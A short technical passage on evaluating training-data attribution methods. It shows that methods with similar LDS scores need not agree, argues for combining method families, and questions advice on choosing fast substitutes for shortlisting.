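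Even a test that uses every score doesn't force two successful methods to agree. If their predictions have Pearson correlations $a$ and $b$ with the outputs of retrained models, the correlation between the two sets of predictions only has to be at least

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

This lower limit is −0.68 for $a=b=0.4$, which is roughly the best LDS in LoRIF's comparison. Two methods could therefore both score 0.4 even if their predictions were uncorrelated. Averaging those uncorrelated predictions on a common scale would raise the correlation with the retrained models to about 0.57. This supports Schoenegger and Roth's suggestion that combining methods from different families may give a fuller account of what influenced a model.

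They also advise anyone who needs a faster substitute for a compute-heavy method, for instance to narrow down the candidates, to choose one from the same family. Average agreement over random documents is weak support for this advice, because a shortlist of 500 documents only needs to include the compute-heavy method's top ten, in any order.
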